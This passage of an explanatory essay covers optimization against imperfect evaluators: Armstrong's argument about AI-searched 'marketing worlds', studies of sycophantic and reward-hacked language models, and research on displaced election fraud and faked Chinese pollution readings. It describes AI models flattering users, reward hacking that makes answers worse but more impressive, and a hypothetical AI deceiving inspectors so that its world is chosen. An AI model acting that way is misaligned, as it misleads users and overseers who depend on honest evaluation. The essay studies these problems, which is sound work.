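His answer depends on how display competes with substance. Suppose a country divides 100 units of effort between public services and display. Spending *s* units on services gives them a quality of 10√*s*, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The inspector scores the country's appearance as that quality plus one point for each unit spent on display, or 10√*s* + (100 − *s*).

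| Design | Effort on services | Real quality | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best country | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The best-looking country | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| A random division of effort | 50 on average | 67 on average | 117 on average |

Here the best-looking country is worse than a random one, so it helps to settle for a country that looks less good. As another reader had argued, this is because real improvements become harder while display stays just as easy. But the random country does well only because every division of effort is equally likely. If most random designs wasted their effort on something other than services or display, the objector would be right to prefer the best-looking one.

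Display can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a score is always too high by the same amount, it still ranks everything correctly, so choosing the top scorer is safe. The danger arises when the judge's errors favour what the search can easily produce. For democracy they probably do, because a ruler can arrange an orderly polling day much more easily than he can accept a rival who could beat him.

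A reader also objected that good things tend to come together. A car designed to be fast and efficient will also be aerodynamic, and a society with good education and little poverty will usually have less crime. Armstrong answered that some worlds may have plenty of two good things, but the world with the most of one need not have much of the other. The reader had suggested asking for a low rate of abortion, and Armstrong said that the extreme case would be a world with no conception, or no humans. The reader's correlations come from ordinary societies, and nothing confines an unlimited search to those.

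### What people approve of

AI assistants provide some evidence of whether approval and quality compete in practice, because developers train them partly on people's ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one language model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter the user mildly and one to flatter the user strongly, while the fourth had no special instructions. In an automated test, each version answered factual questions and was then pressed repeatedly to accept a wrong answer. Accuracy was 81.9% for the version instructed to put accuracy first, 59.6% for the one with no special instructions and 8.7% for the strong flatterer.

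About 400 people then used these versions, half to discuss policies such as a four-day working week and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. A developer who selected among the four by these ratings would discard the most accurate one. But the flattering versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary version, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions. The ratings also came from different tasks than the accuracy figures. People seem to have marked the model down for frankness without marking it up for extra flattery. A search guided by their ratings could still drift towards the strongly flattering version, because nothing in the ratings would count against it.

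Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar tension outside the laboratory. They used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against those values. Each severe form occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In separate data from users who had chosen to give feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than usual. The analysis mostly measured potential harm, and some users may want to defer to somebody. Still, a model trained to predict human preferences and to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage risky answers either.

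Neither study trained a model to win approval and tracked the effects. Researchers who do this usually replace human judges with a program so that they can get enough judgments. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that true reward, as measured by the stand-in judge, rose at first and then fell as training moved the model further from its starting point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical answers marked against a checklist. The score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the checklist score kept rising to 72%.

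*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions, and the result resembled a small marketing world. On 320 unseen questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and their score for looking lawyerly rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The rewards were automated, so this isn't evidence about human approval, but a client who judged lawyers by their jargon would also have preferred the worse answers.

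### Limiting the search or inspecting the process

Limiting the search assumes that someone knows when to stop. In the medical example, the best point to stop was around step 240, but this was clear only from the separate test. Someone choosing a whole society has no separate test of how good it really is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that developers can slow the decline by repeatedly collecting new human feedback, but they gain less each time.

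Armstrong suggested limiting the choice to realistic worlds. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions have 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 33 million, possible outcomes, which is probably too few to include a marketing world by chance. This assumes that none of the decisions leads to an AI that would try to impress the inspectors. A reader imagined that one decision is whether to buy shares in a start-up that will later build an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI exists only if the inspectors choose its world, so it has a reason to make that world appealing. It could even make the world dangerous to look at by covering it with billboards that tell the inspectors how to build the AI.

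Accepting the first world that is good enough works only if whoever supplies the candidates isn't trying to deceive. Armstrong conceded that with the evil AI, settling for good enough is at least as dangerous as asking for the best, and probably more so. The AI can offer a siren world first, and the inspectors will stop looking.

Another reader proposed giving the AI only half of the criteria and checking how often its worlds also met the other half. *Rubric Dropout* applies a related idea to training by leaving out part of the checklist. Such a test can expose a search that optimizes only for the criteria it was given, but it relies on the hidden criteria resembling the ones nobody thought of. People may have missed those because they are harder to notice or describe.

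Inspectors could examine the process as well as the result. One reader wanted designs in an open format, so that people or other AIs could check whether the inhabitants were really free. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports examining methods, though its evidence comes from a narrower setting. Language models rewarded only for changing people's beliefs behaved much worse, including by making things up. Clearer guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took account of the methods could improve both conduct and persuasiveness. This approach assumes that the judges can recognise a bad method.

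Armstrong argued that any extra check becomes another condition for the search to satisfy. If a world must pass a summary, an automated check and a visit, the search will find one that passes all three. That is true if the search can optimise against every check, but inspectors can also restrict the search, for example by denying it any model of the people who will judge its results. It would then be less able to exploit those people's weaknesses, but also less able to find out what they want.

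Paul Christiano, whose proposal had partly prompted the post, asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation requires people to have mostly solved the problem of specifying their values. Building the search first is therefore easier, which gives us reason to expect that people will, but doesn't justify doing so.

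Another suggestion was to prefer actions that people can reverse. They could then try a small change, live with it, and undo it if they had been wrong, without having to judge a whole future in advance. This is close to Popper's condition for democracy, that citizens can remove their rulers. The suggestion works only if the change leaves people able to notice their mistake and still wanting to correct it.

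## What happens to fraud when elections are watched

Unlike Armstrong's unlimited search, election rigging is limited by money, time and helpers, so an extra check may take away votes that the riggers can't recover in another way. Researchers can measure this because observer groups have sometimes let them choose at random which polling stations to watch. If fraud falls at the watched stations, it may have stopped or moved to another station, method or time. The government may also turn its attention to the observers.

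### Observers in Ghana

Ghana's 2012 presidential election was close, and the winner got 50.7% of the vote. Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016, *Electoral Fraud or Violence*) ran an experiment during it with the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO), a non-partisan Ghanaian group. They chose 60 constituencies in four regions and took a random 30% of the polling stations in each, 2,310 in all. They then randomly assigned each constituency to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of its sampled stations. The experiment's observers were therefore at only about 9%, 15% or 24% of all the stations in a constituency. Each observer stayed at one station from the opening of the polls to the end of the public count.

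Ballot stuffing and repeat voting raise turnout. Observers were assigned to stations at random, so higher turnout at the unobserved stations is a sign of fraud. Turnout was 4.5 percentage points lower at the observed stations (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 8), and intimidation was 7 points less common. The interval for turnout almost includes zero, but there is stronger evidence that suspiciously high turnout was also rarer with observers present, under two different definitions.

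To test whether parties had moved their fraud elsewhere, Asunka and colleagues looked only at polling stations without observers. They compared those in constituencies assigned many observers in the experiment with those in constituencies assigned few. If parties shift fraud to unobserved stations, it should be more common at those stations when there are more observers nearby.

| Constituency | Fraud at unobserved stations | Intimidation at unobserved stations | Overall effect of more observers |
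|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Turnout 6 to 7 points lower, possibly by chance | 10 to 24 points more common | Less fraud, but no less intimidation |
| Party stronghold | Slightly more cases of suspicious turnout, possibly by chance | 11 to 12 points less common | Little change in fraud, but much less intimidation |

Asunka and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tactic requires. A party needs cooperative officials at another station to move fraud there, and it can find them more easily in its stronghold. Intimidation takes only a few hired men, but in a stronghold they would mostly be frightening the party's own supporters. In competitive constituencies, intimidation at unobserved stations rose by 24 points where there was a medium number of observers but by only 10 where there were the most, which fits displacement poorly. The constituencies with the most observers had fewer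 unobserved stations to measure, so the difference may be noise. Alternatively, the large number of observers may have deterred some of the hired men altogether.

*Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, Hanson's brief on the same experiment, uses more direct signs of fraud, such as more ballots in the box than people who had voted. By a combined measure, fraud was about 60% less likely at observed stations. In constituencies with many observers, recording more votes than there were registered voters, one kind of fraud, rose by 13% at unobserved stations. Hanson concludes that observers reduced fraud overall.

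The size of the overall reduction depends on how many stations observers covered. Suppose 100 cases of fraud would have occurred, spread evenly over all stations, and observers covered 24% of them. They would cut the 24 cases at their own stations to about 10, while the 76 cases elsewhere would rise to about 86. The total would fall only to about 96, because roughly two-thirds of the fraud prevented at observed stations would have moved elsewhere. A rise of 19% elsewhere, instead of 13%, would have cancelled the gain, and it would probably be hard to distinguish the two in an experiment of this size. The calculation is rough, since the percentages come from different measures and CODEO also had observers outside the experiment, but it shows how a large reduction at observed stations can produce only a small one overall.

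### Machines that failed when nobody watched

In the same election, Ghana used fingerprint machines at all 26,000 polling stations for the first time, to stop people from voting twice or in someone else's name. Golden, Ofosu and Sonnet (2021), in *Biometric Identification Machine Failure and Electoral Fraud*, used CODEO's random assignment of observers to study whether observation affected machine failures. The machine failed at some point during the day at a third of the stations without an observer, about twice the rate at observed stations. CODEO had told its observers not to touch the equipment, so they probably did not keep the machines running themselves.

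Golden and colleagues suspect that the machines were sabotaged. Each main party could have a representative inside the station, who could pocket the spare batteries or leave the machine in the sun until it overheated. Once it had failed, people could impersonate other voters if officials went back to paper registers, and someone could stuff the ballot box while the staff were busy with the machine. Machines failed more often in competitive constituencies. Signs of fraud were more common where machines had failed, especially at stations without an observer.

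Failures also had innocent causes. The staff had little training and did not always change the batteries on schedule, and an observer's presence may have made them more careful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that observers reduced failures, but it can't establish how many were deliberate.

CODEO reported that machines broke down at about 19% of stations, but its observers could report only on the stations they watched, where machines failed least often. If the stations in the experiment were typical, the national figure was closer to 30%.

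### Cameras in polling stations

Governments sometimes install the checks themselves. After protests over Russia's parliamentary election of 2011, Vladimir Putin ordered webcams for all 95,000 polling stations, costing half a billion dollars, according to The Moscow Times (2021). For the presidential election of 2018, the election commission recommended cameras at stations with more than 1,000 registered voters. Faikina's *Illusive Transparency* compared stations just above and just below this threshold, which should have been much alike apart from the cameras. The cameras reduced votes for Putin by about 8%, apparently by discouraging ballot stuffing. But fraud in his favour rose at neighbouring stations without cameras, and by Faikina's rough estimate this offset more than half of the reduction.

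Cameras can also change the method of fraud. Azerbaijan was the first country to put them in polling stations. The political scientist Fredrik Sjoberg compared stations there with and without cameras, after matching them by size, district, past turnout and competitiveness. Turnout was lower at those with cameras, which suggests less ballot stuffing. He then examined the last digits of the vote totals.

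Suppose a station reports 347 votes for a candidate. Her popularity explains why the total is in the three hundreds, but only chance explains why it ends in 7 and not in 6 or 8. Across many honest totals of this size, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about a tenth of the time. People who invent totals tend to repeat digits, which the second-digit method also relies on. To measure how far the digits depart from chance, researchers calculate

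χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the number of times a digit comes last, E is the number of times it should, and the sum runs over all ten digits. With 200 totals, each digit should come last 20 times. If 38 totals end in 0 and 18 end in each of the other digits, χ² is 18²/20 + 9 × 2²/20 = 18. Honest counts would produce a value at least this high less than 4% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers conventionally take a value below 5% as evidence of something other than chance. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, argue that the test needs only very weak assumptions about how votes are distributed.

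Sjoberg found that the last digits of the vote totals were consistent with chance at stations without cameras (p = 0.61) but departed from chance at the 5% level at stations with cameras. He concluded that officials who could no longer stuff ballot boxes had invented the totals instead. The stations without cameras may have had just as much fraud, because if someone stuffs a box and the clerks then count every ballot in it, the last digit of the total is still random.

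This evidence is suggestive, but not conclusive. A result that is significant at the 5% level in one group of stations but not in the other doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. Officials can also randomise last digits as easily as second ones. But the results of Azerbaijan's 2013 presidential election also contained too many zeros, according to *A Few Thoughts on Azerbaijan's Presidential Election* (2013). Just over 40% of stations reported no invalid ballots, although voters commonly spoil some by mistake.

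Sjoberg argues in his abstract, reproduced on the blog Election Updates, that the cameras did not reduce the ruling party's share of the vote. If he is right, displacement was complete. An earlier study, summarised in *Azerbaijan Webcam Redux* (2010), also found lower turnout at stations with cameras, but support for the government's side in a referendum was lower there too, so officials may have been unable to replace every vote they lost.

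Some methods of fraud are easier for the public to see than others, even if the number of false votes stays the same. Good Authority's *Implications of Finding that Webcams Shift Locus of Electoral Fraud* (2012) points out that a video of somebody stuffing a ballot box is more likely to convince citizens than a statistical test of the digits in vote totals. Cameras could therefore make cheating safer for a ruler if they push officials into inventing totals out of view.

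Cameras can also record the cheating. Radio Azadliq's *Candid Camera* reported that poll workers in Azerbaijan's presidential election of April 2018 briefly blocked a camera and appeared to switch a ballot box. Meduza's *Activists claim evidence that official reported turnout in Putin's latest re-election was dramatically inflated* (2018) describes a review of footage from randomly selected stations in five Russian regions with unusually high turnout. The activists concluded that the true turnout was between a half and a fifth of the official figure. In 2021 the Russian authorities restricted public access to the video, which made it harder for activists to repeat such a review even with the cameras still in place.

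Human observers may be harder to get around, because they can follow the ballots from the box to the count. According to The American Prospect's *Making Voters Count* (2012), randomly assigned domestic observers lowered turnout by 1 to 3 points in Sjoberg's field experiments, and in Georgia in 2008 they also seemed to reduce the number of made-up vote totals. Sjoberg suggests that parties then turn to buying votes and intimidating voters, which he calls a perverse form of empowerment, since a party that can't make up the result at least has to deal with the voters.

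### Cheating before polling day

For Armenia's 2003 presidential election, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional body that observes elections, gave its teams lists of polling stations to visit. Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, treats the lists as close to random, because the staff who drew them up knew almost nothing about the stations except where they were. In the first round, President Robert Kocharian's share of the vote was about 6 percentage points lower at the stations the observers visited. The observers covered more of the capital than of other regions, but the gap barely changed when Hyde allowed for urban areas and for stations near Nagorno-Karabakh, where Kocharian was especially strong. He finished with 49.48%, just short of the majority he needed, so the observers may have forced him into a run-off.

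In the 2007 parliamentary election, Kocharian and his allies relied on biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them. Pro-government parties won, and observers gave the election a passing grade, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Are election observers obsolete?* (2012). In terms of the example of the president with 100 voters, the interference had moved from the vote and the count to who may speak.

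The magazine takes the example from the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno, who studied 944 elections held between 1990 and 2007. They found that high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law, public administration and media freedom. A ruler who expects observers at the count can appoint loyal judges or silence a broadcaster months beforehand. A stuffed ballot box affects one election, but the judges continue to decide land disputes and criminal cases after the observers leave. If monitoring causes rulers to switch to these methods, it can lead to more harm than the fraud it prevents.

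This association doesn't prove that monitors caused the decline. Good monitors may be especially keen to visit countries where institutions are already in trouble and would have got worse anyway. But foreign governments do give rulers a reason to cheat before election day. The United States and the European Union didn't condemn Ukraine's 2004 presidential election until evidence of falsified votes emerged, even though the government had already cracked down on independent news media and somebody had poisoned the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. The better missions now also watch voter registration and the campaign, but they still find it harder to establish who is responsible for biased broadcasting than for ballot-box stuffing.

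### Friendly observers

A government that can't satisfy its observers can invite *low-quality monitors*, also known as zombie monitors, which are neither willing nor able to report fraud. They may send only a few people, who visit hardly any polling stations and sometimes praise the election before voting ends. They attended about 23% of national elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable. An OSCE observer told Forbidden Stories, in *Azerbaijan's business of election observation*, that such missions often visited only a few stations, or a large number in record time, and that their press statements often served to discredit independent findings.

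Rulers' wish to hide fraud doesn't explain all of this growth. Countries with close ties to Russia, or with membership in mostly authoritarian regional organisations, are more likely to host low-quality monitors, and some democracies host them too. The classification behind these figures can also be too harsh. It lists SADC as a low-quality monitor, even though SADC criticised Tanzania's election in 2025.

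A friendly verdict from monitors can help a ruler even if few people believe it. In *Competing Verdicts*, Morrison, Savun and colleagues studied 115 countries that were not liberal democracies between 1990 and 2012, and found less unrest after elections when monitors disagreed. They argue that disagreement makes people less sure how bad the election was.

Governments also attack critical observers directly. Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, called the European Union's observers a "delegation of spies" in 2021. *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026) tested both tactics by describing an imaginary disputed election in Kenya to about 1,000 Kenyan citizens and about 200 current and former US foreign policy officials. A critical report from observers lowered both groups' opinion of the election. Some participants then saw a reply in which the government attacked the observers or cited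 the approval of a friendly mission.

Neither reply changed the Kenyans' overall opinion. Both partly restored the officials' opinion and reduced their support for punishments such as suspending aid, although attacking the observers also provoked some backlash. Rival verdicts can discourage protest even if they don't persuade citizens, because someone deciding whether to join a protest has to guess what other people believe, not just what happened at the polls. The officials' response is more worrying, since foreign officials know less about a country's elections than its citizens do and have more say over its aid.

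### How much of the fraud comes back

If researchers look only for ballot stuffing, they will mistake a switch to invented totals for a drop in fraud. They can avoid this by measuring the ruler's margin of victory, which every method of fraud is meant to increase. If he can replace every vote he loses because of observers, his margin should be the same whether or not they come.

*Tying Incumbents' Hands* (Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino, 2018) examined 580 elections in 108 countries between 1976 and 2009. When international observers were present, incumbents in dictatorships won by smaller margins and were more likely to lose, while observers made no clear difference in democracies. Rulers who invite observers may differ from those who don't. The study used two statistical methods to correct for this, but neither can do so with certainty. Judith Kelley's *Monitoring Democracy* (2012) similarly found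 that high-quality monitors were associated with better elections and more changes of government.

If a ruler wants the credible win that Higashijima describes, a smaller margin could be another form of deception. But he wouldn't give up office to look honest, so the defeats are better evidence than the smaller margins that displacement is usually incomplete.

Hyde's results from Armenia also suggest that some fraud disappears. In the run-off, Kocharian still did about 4 points worse at stations that observers had visited only in the first round, perhaps because officials expected them to return. If officials had moved fraud to stations without observers, her comparison would exaggerate the benefit, because it would count the same false votes twice, as a fall at observed stations and a rise at the others. Moving fraud was probably harder in Armenia, where the teams kept their routes secret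 and drove from station to station, than in Ghana, where party workers could phone one another about an observer who stayed in one place all day.

A change in the vote at observed stations isn't always evidence of fraud either. There was little sign of organised cheating in Indonesia's presidential run-off of 2004, and the incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, lost and left office peacefully. Hyde arranged for the Carter Center, an American observer group, to assign its observers at random, and Megawati received more votes where they went. Hyde thinks this was because officials followed the rules more closely when foreigners were watching.

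Faikina suggests monitoring every polling station so that fraud can't move to unwatched stations nearby. That would help, but it wouldn't stop officials from inventing totals off camera or a ruler from silencing broadcasters beforehand. Cameras can also make people more confident than they should be. Before Russia's local elections in 2019, Faikina told a random half of 1,097 survey respondents that many stations would have cameras. Among people who had not heard of see-through ballot boxes, another transparency measure, this raised the share who fully trusted the results from 22.6% to 29.3% and the share willing to vote for the ruling party from 25.8% to 34.5%. Some extra trust was reasonable, because cameras had reduced fraud in 2018. But anyone who judged the cameras only by the stations they covered would have estimated a reduction more than twice as large as the real one.

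## What happens to pollution data when measurement is automated or outsourced

Pollution figures are easier to check than election results, because satellites can measure the haze over a city whatever its officials report. Election researchers have no independent count of the honest votes, so they have to infer fraud from turnout and the digits in vote counts. In China, local officials at first reported their own pollution figures. The central government later had the monitoring stations report automatically, and then handed the stations over to outside firms, but after each change some officials found another way to make the air look cleaner.

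### Counting blue-sky days

From 2000, 113 Chinese cities had to publish an air pollution index every day. The index followed whichever of three pollutants was worst, usually PM10, which consists of particles no more than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a *blue-sky day*, whatever colour the sky was. Between 2006 and 2010, air quality was worth 20 points in a city's annual environmental assessment. A city got all 20 if at least 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. In between, it scored

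20 × (p − 30)/55,

where p is the percentage of blue-sky days. One more blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point. The limit for PM10 was 150 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), so cutting it from 300 to 151 earned nothing, while cutting it from 151 to 149 earned the tenth. Officials' promotions depended partly on such scores, and their own bureaus supplied the figures.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained confidential daily figures for these cities from 2001 to 2010. They compared how often each city reported PM10 just below the limit and just above it, using

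θ = ln f<sup>+</sup> − ln f<sup>−</sup>,

where f<sup>−</sup> and f<sup>+</sup> are the heights of the distribution immediately below and above the limit. If readings just below the limit are twice as common as readings just above it, θ is ln(½), or about −0.69. In honest data it should be close to zero. A mayor can shut factories when the year's target is in danger, and this really does clean the air and produce more days below the limit. But no mayor controls the weather well enough to hit 149 and avoid 151, so shutdowns should produce a gradual bulge, not a sudden break.

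In their main test, Ghanem and Zhang found a significant break in 61 cities, about 55% of the sample. Chance alone would have produced five or six. They found no such evidence for the other two pollutants, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. A second test, which compared similar cities, suggested that officials were most likely to manipulate the figures on clear, still days, when a false report is hardest to notice. Some of this may not have required inventing numbers, because a daily PM10 average needed only twelve hours of readings, and a bureau could blame faulty equipment and discard the worst hours.

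The test can't detect a city that subtracts the same amount every day, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a discontinuity. It also doesn't show how many days were false. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimate that between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were false. In a year with 300 reported blue-sky days, that would be 12 to 50 days.

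Chen and colleagues' *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found the same break in 37 large cities, but also found that the index correlated with visibility and with satellite measurements of haze. Residents could still use the index to tell that one week was worse than another, even if they couldn't trust a reading of 99.

### Sending the readings straight to Beijing

The central government then connected the stations to a national network, with deadlines of 1 January 2013 for the first group of cities and 1 January 2014 for the second. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, but readings now went to Beijing and to public websites every hour, before a local bureau could edit them. The software raised an alert if readings from nearby stations were inconsistent, and a daily PM10 average needed at least 20 hours of data.

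That last detail allowed Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, to estimate how much pollution officials had been hiding. They collected the exact switching dates for 654 stations in 123 cities and used a *regression discontinuity design*, a method for detecting a jump at a cut-off. They fitted one trend to the readings before a station's switch and another to those after it, then measured the gap between the two on the day of the switch. If the first trend ends at 65 µg/m³ and the second begins at 100, the jump is 35. A new data connection should not change the actual pollution level, so a jump suggests that the earlier figures were too low.

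When stations were automated, reported pollution jumped by about 35 µg/m³ on average, or 35% of the average level after automation. Many cities switched on 1 January, during China's most polluted season, so Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for the month and the weather. They also compared stations that switched in January 2013 with the nearest stations that switched a year later, which went through the same winter. Reported pollution at the stations that switched first rose by roughly 24% to 32% relative to the others, and the difference lasted through the year.

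Their main check used two NASA satellites that measure *aerosol optical depth*, the amount of sunlight that particles block on the way to the ground. With the same adjustments, this measure showed practically no jump when the stations switched. Monitors at US consulates showed no significant jump either. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and got similar ones with different weather data. In one subset of the data, they found a jump in the satellite measure, but it was too small to matter.

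Under-reporting varied widely between cities. Of 74 cities with enough data to study separately, 33 had a statistically significant upward jump in reported pollution after automation, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 µg/m³. One station in Zhuzhou had reported about 11 µg/m³ with hardly any variation, but after automation its readings became several times higher and began to vary with the seasons. Readings at one Beijing station changed little. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air were more likely to have under-reported.

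Residents seem to have acted on the new figures. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after automation, but the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time, which may explain part of the increase.

Once monitoring was automated, local officials could no longer edit the figures, but they could still choose where to reduce pollution. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* reports that local governments concentrated on areas near the monitors, where satellite data show that pollution fell by 3.2% relative to places farther away. According to a summary of the study by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2025), the effect on whole cities was small and not statistically significant. Cleaning the air mainly where it is measured games the monitoring system, but it isn't tampering, because people near the monitors did breathe cleaner air.

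### Cotton in the samplers

Automation protects pollution readings while they are sent from the instrument to Beijing, but local officials can still manipulate the air that the instrument samples. Officials in the city of Hanzhong sprayed water around their monitoring stations to keep the dust down, and officials in nearby Xi'an went inside the stations to tamper with the sampling.

On 4 February 2016, an air monitoring station in Xi'an's Chang'an district moved to the roof of a university building. Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reported that district officials helped with the move and secretly copied the key. Li Sen, the head of the district's monitoring unit, also learned the password to the equipment. He and his subordinates then stuffed cotton into the samplers to filter out particles. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal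 How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reported that the court papers listed 28 acts of tampering in about a month. Li testified that his superior, He Limin, had ordered him "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". Investigators found ten cotton masks in Li's office, five of them cut up.

The samplers and the data connection did their job throughout, so Beijing received an accurate measurement of air that had passed through a mask. The neighbouring stations gave the officials away. InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law, gives these PM10 readings in its summary of the judgment:

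| Time | Blocked station | Average of nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | Fell from 361 to 213 | Rose from 316 to 361 |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. | Rose from 188 to 426 | Fell from 318 to 310 |

The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during an audit on 5 March. Two of the men returned over the next few days to delete surveillance footage, but the police arrested all five people involved.

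In June 2017 the Xi'an Intermediate People's Court convicted them of disrupting a computer information system. It reasoned that the samplers were part of the system, so blocking them disrupted it just as attacking its software would have. It judged the consequences severe because the false readings had appeared online every hour and the environment ministry had used them to rank 74 cities. Li got 22 months in prison, He got 19, and the other three got 15 or 16. The defendant He had argued that he merely let the others do it, and said he was under "immense pressure" because his performance review depended on the readings. In a separate case, the court also jailed two officials from another district, Yanliang. One of them had moved the samplers out of view of the security cameras before putting the cotton in.

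The automated network therefore helped to catch tampering that officials would not have needed if they had reported the figures themselves. But comparing stations works best against clumsy tampering. If officials had put a thin layer of cotton in every sampler in the city and left it there, no station would have stood out from its neighbours and no reading would have jumped by 127% in an hour.

### The firms that ran the stations

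A private firm from Wuhan was already maintaining the Chang'an station when Li copied the key. The ministry had decided to take the stations away from local bureaus, and in late 2015 it invited bids to run nearly all of the roughly 1,500 stations in the national network. It divided the cities into 12 lots and gave two lots to each of six firms. The ministry paid the firms itself, and most lots combined cities from several distant provinces so that no firm would become too close to one set of officials.

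Local governments could still hire the same firms for other work, such as monitoring industrial zones or supplying equipment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025) used these contracts to test whether cities had tried to win over their monitors. The ministry had assigned each city's stations to one of six firms, and the six groups of cities looked similar beforehand in income, population, industry and pollution. The researchers could therefore compare a city's contracts with its own station operator to its contracts with the other five firms, before and after the change. The chance that a city signed at least one contract with its own operator in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other firms, from a base of 12.5%.

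The increase came from cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress, and so still eligible for promotion. The researchers found no effect in cities with older secretaries. This makes it less likely that cities hired their operators only out of familiarity, since older secretaries would have got to know the operators too.

Across the country, both station readings and satellite estimates fell around the time of the change, but the satellite estimates fell about two months earlier. Fisman and colleagues suggest that cities stopped tampering and reduced real pollution when the ministry announced the tender. The first would have raised the reported figures and the second lowered them, so the effects would have cancelled out at first. Afterwards, the satellite estimates stayed roughly level while the station readings kept falling.

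The timing of individual contracts gives more direct evidence. After a city signed a contract with the firm operating its stations, reported pollution at those stations fell by 3.3% to 5%, depending on the measure, but satellite estimates for the area within 10 kilometres of them showed no significant change. Fisman and colleagues conclude that the contracts worked as an implicit bargain, in which the firm helped the city report cleaner air in return for business.

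The researchers didn't observe any firm altering a reading, and the satellite estimates are imprecise enough to miss a small real improvement. A city might also have cleaned up the few streets around each station, which would hardly show in an average over 10 kilometres. But the penalties for air pollution are evidence against this. After a contract, they became more common for factories 30 to 45 kilometres from a station, but not for those within 15 kilometres, which tended to be larger and dirtier. A city trying to improve the air around its stations would have started with the nearby factories.

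The bargain explains only part of the national divergence. About 13% of cities signed such contracts, and by the researchers' preferred estimate, reported PM2.5 (the finest particles) fell by 6.1% in those cities. Nationally, reported PM2.5 fell by 4.2% between November 2017 and October 2018. The contracts therefore account for 0.13 × 6.1/4.2, or about 19%, of the national decline. In the 2026 version of the paper, Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of any improvement from outsourcing in cities with such contracts. A figure above 100% would mean that those cities ended up worse off than they would have been without outsourcing.

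The ministry could bar firms that run a city's stations from working for that city. Fisman and colleagues point out that fewer firms might then bid to run the stations.

### How much each change improved the data

Greenstone and colleagues used the relationship between satellite, weather and station data after automation to estimate what the stations should have reported before it. The corrected PM10 average was 29% above the reported one, so the official figures had been about 22% too low. The contracts lowered reported PM2.5 by about 6% in 13% of cities, or by 0.8% averaged over all cities. The two estimates concern different pollutants and partly different cities, and the second covers only one kind of tampering. Even if all tampering after automation lowered readings by several times that average, officials would have regained only a small part of the underreporting that automation ended.

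The effect of outsourcing is less clear. *Does the market tell the truth?* (Niu and Gao, 2024) found that China's environmental data became more accurate after outside firms got involved. This is compatible with the evidence of collusion, because most cities signed no contract with their operator, and Fisman and colleagues make no claim about the overall effect of outsourcing. A cautious reader could trust the current figures to distinguish a dirty city from a clean one, but doubt a 4% improvement in a city that has just hired its own monitor.

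All of these estimates rely on satellites, which are a good check partly because no official is yet promoted for good satellite readings. If Beijing ranked mayors by those readings, they couldn't stuff cotton into the instrument, but they could still change when factories ran. The two NASA satellites pass over in the late morning and early afternoon and can't measure haze through cloud, so mayors could move the dirtiest work to the night or to overcast days. Something similar has happened with ground monitors in the United States, where the economist Eric Zou found in 2021 that air was dirtier on days when part-time monitors were switched off.

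Officials could also manipulate how satellite readings are converted into ground-level estimates. A satellite measures haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so a ministry needs a model to estimate the pollution people breathe. If it calibrates the model with station readings, as Greenstone and colleagues did, tampering at the stations could distort the satellite figures too. Still, a satellite covers the whole city, so a mayor could no longer improve his score by cleaning only the streets around the monitors. He would have to cut pollution from the factories 40 kilometres away, at least on clear mornings, when the satellite can measure it.
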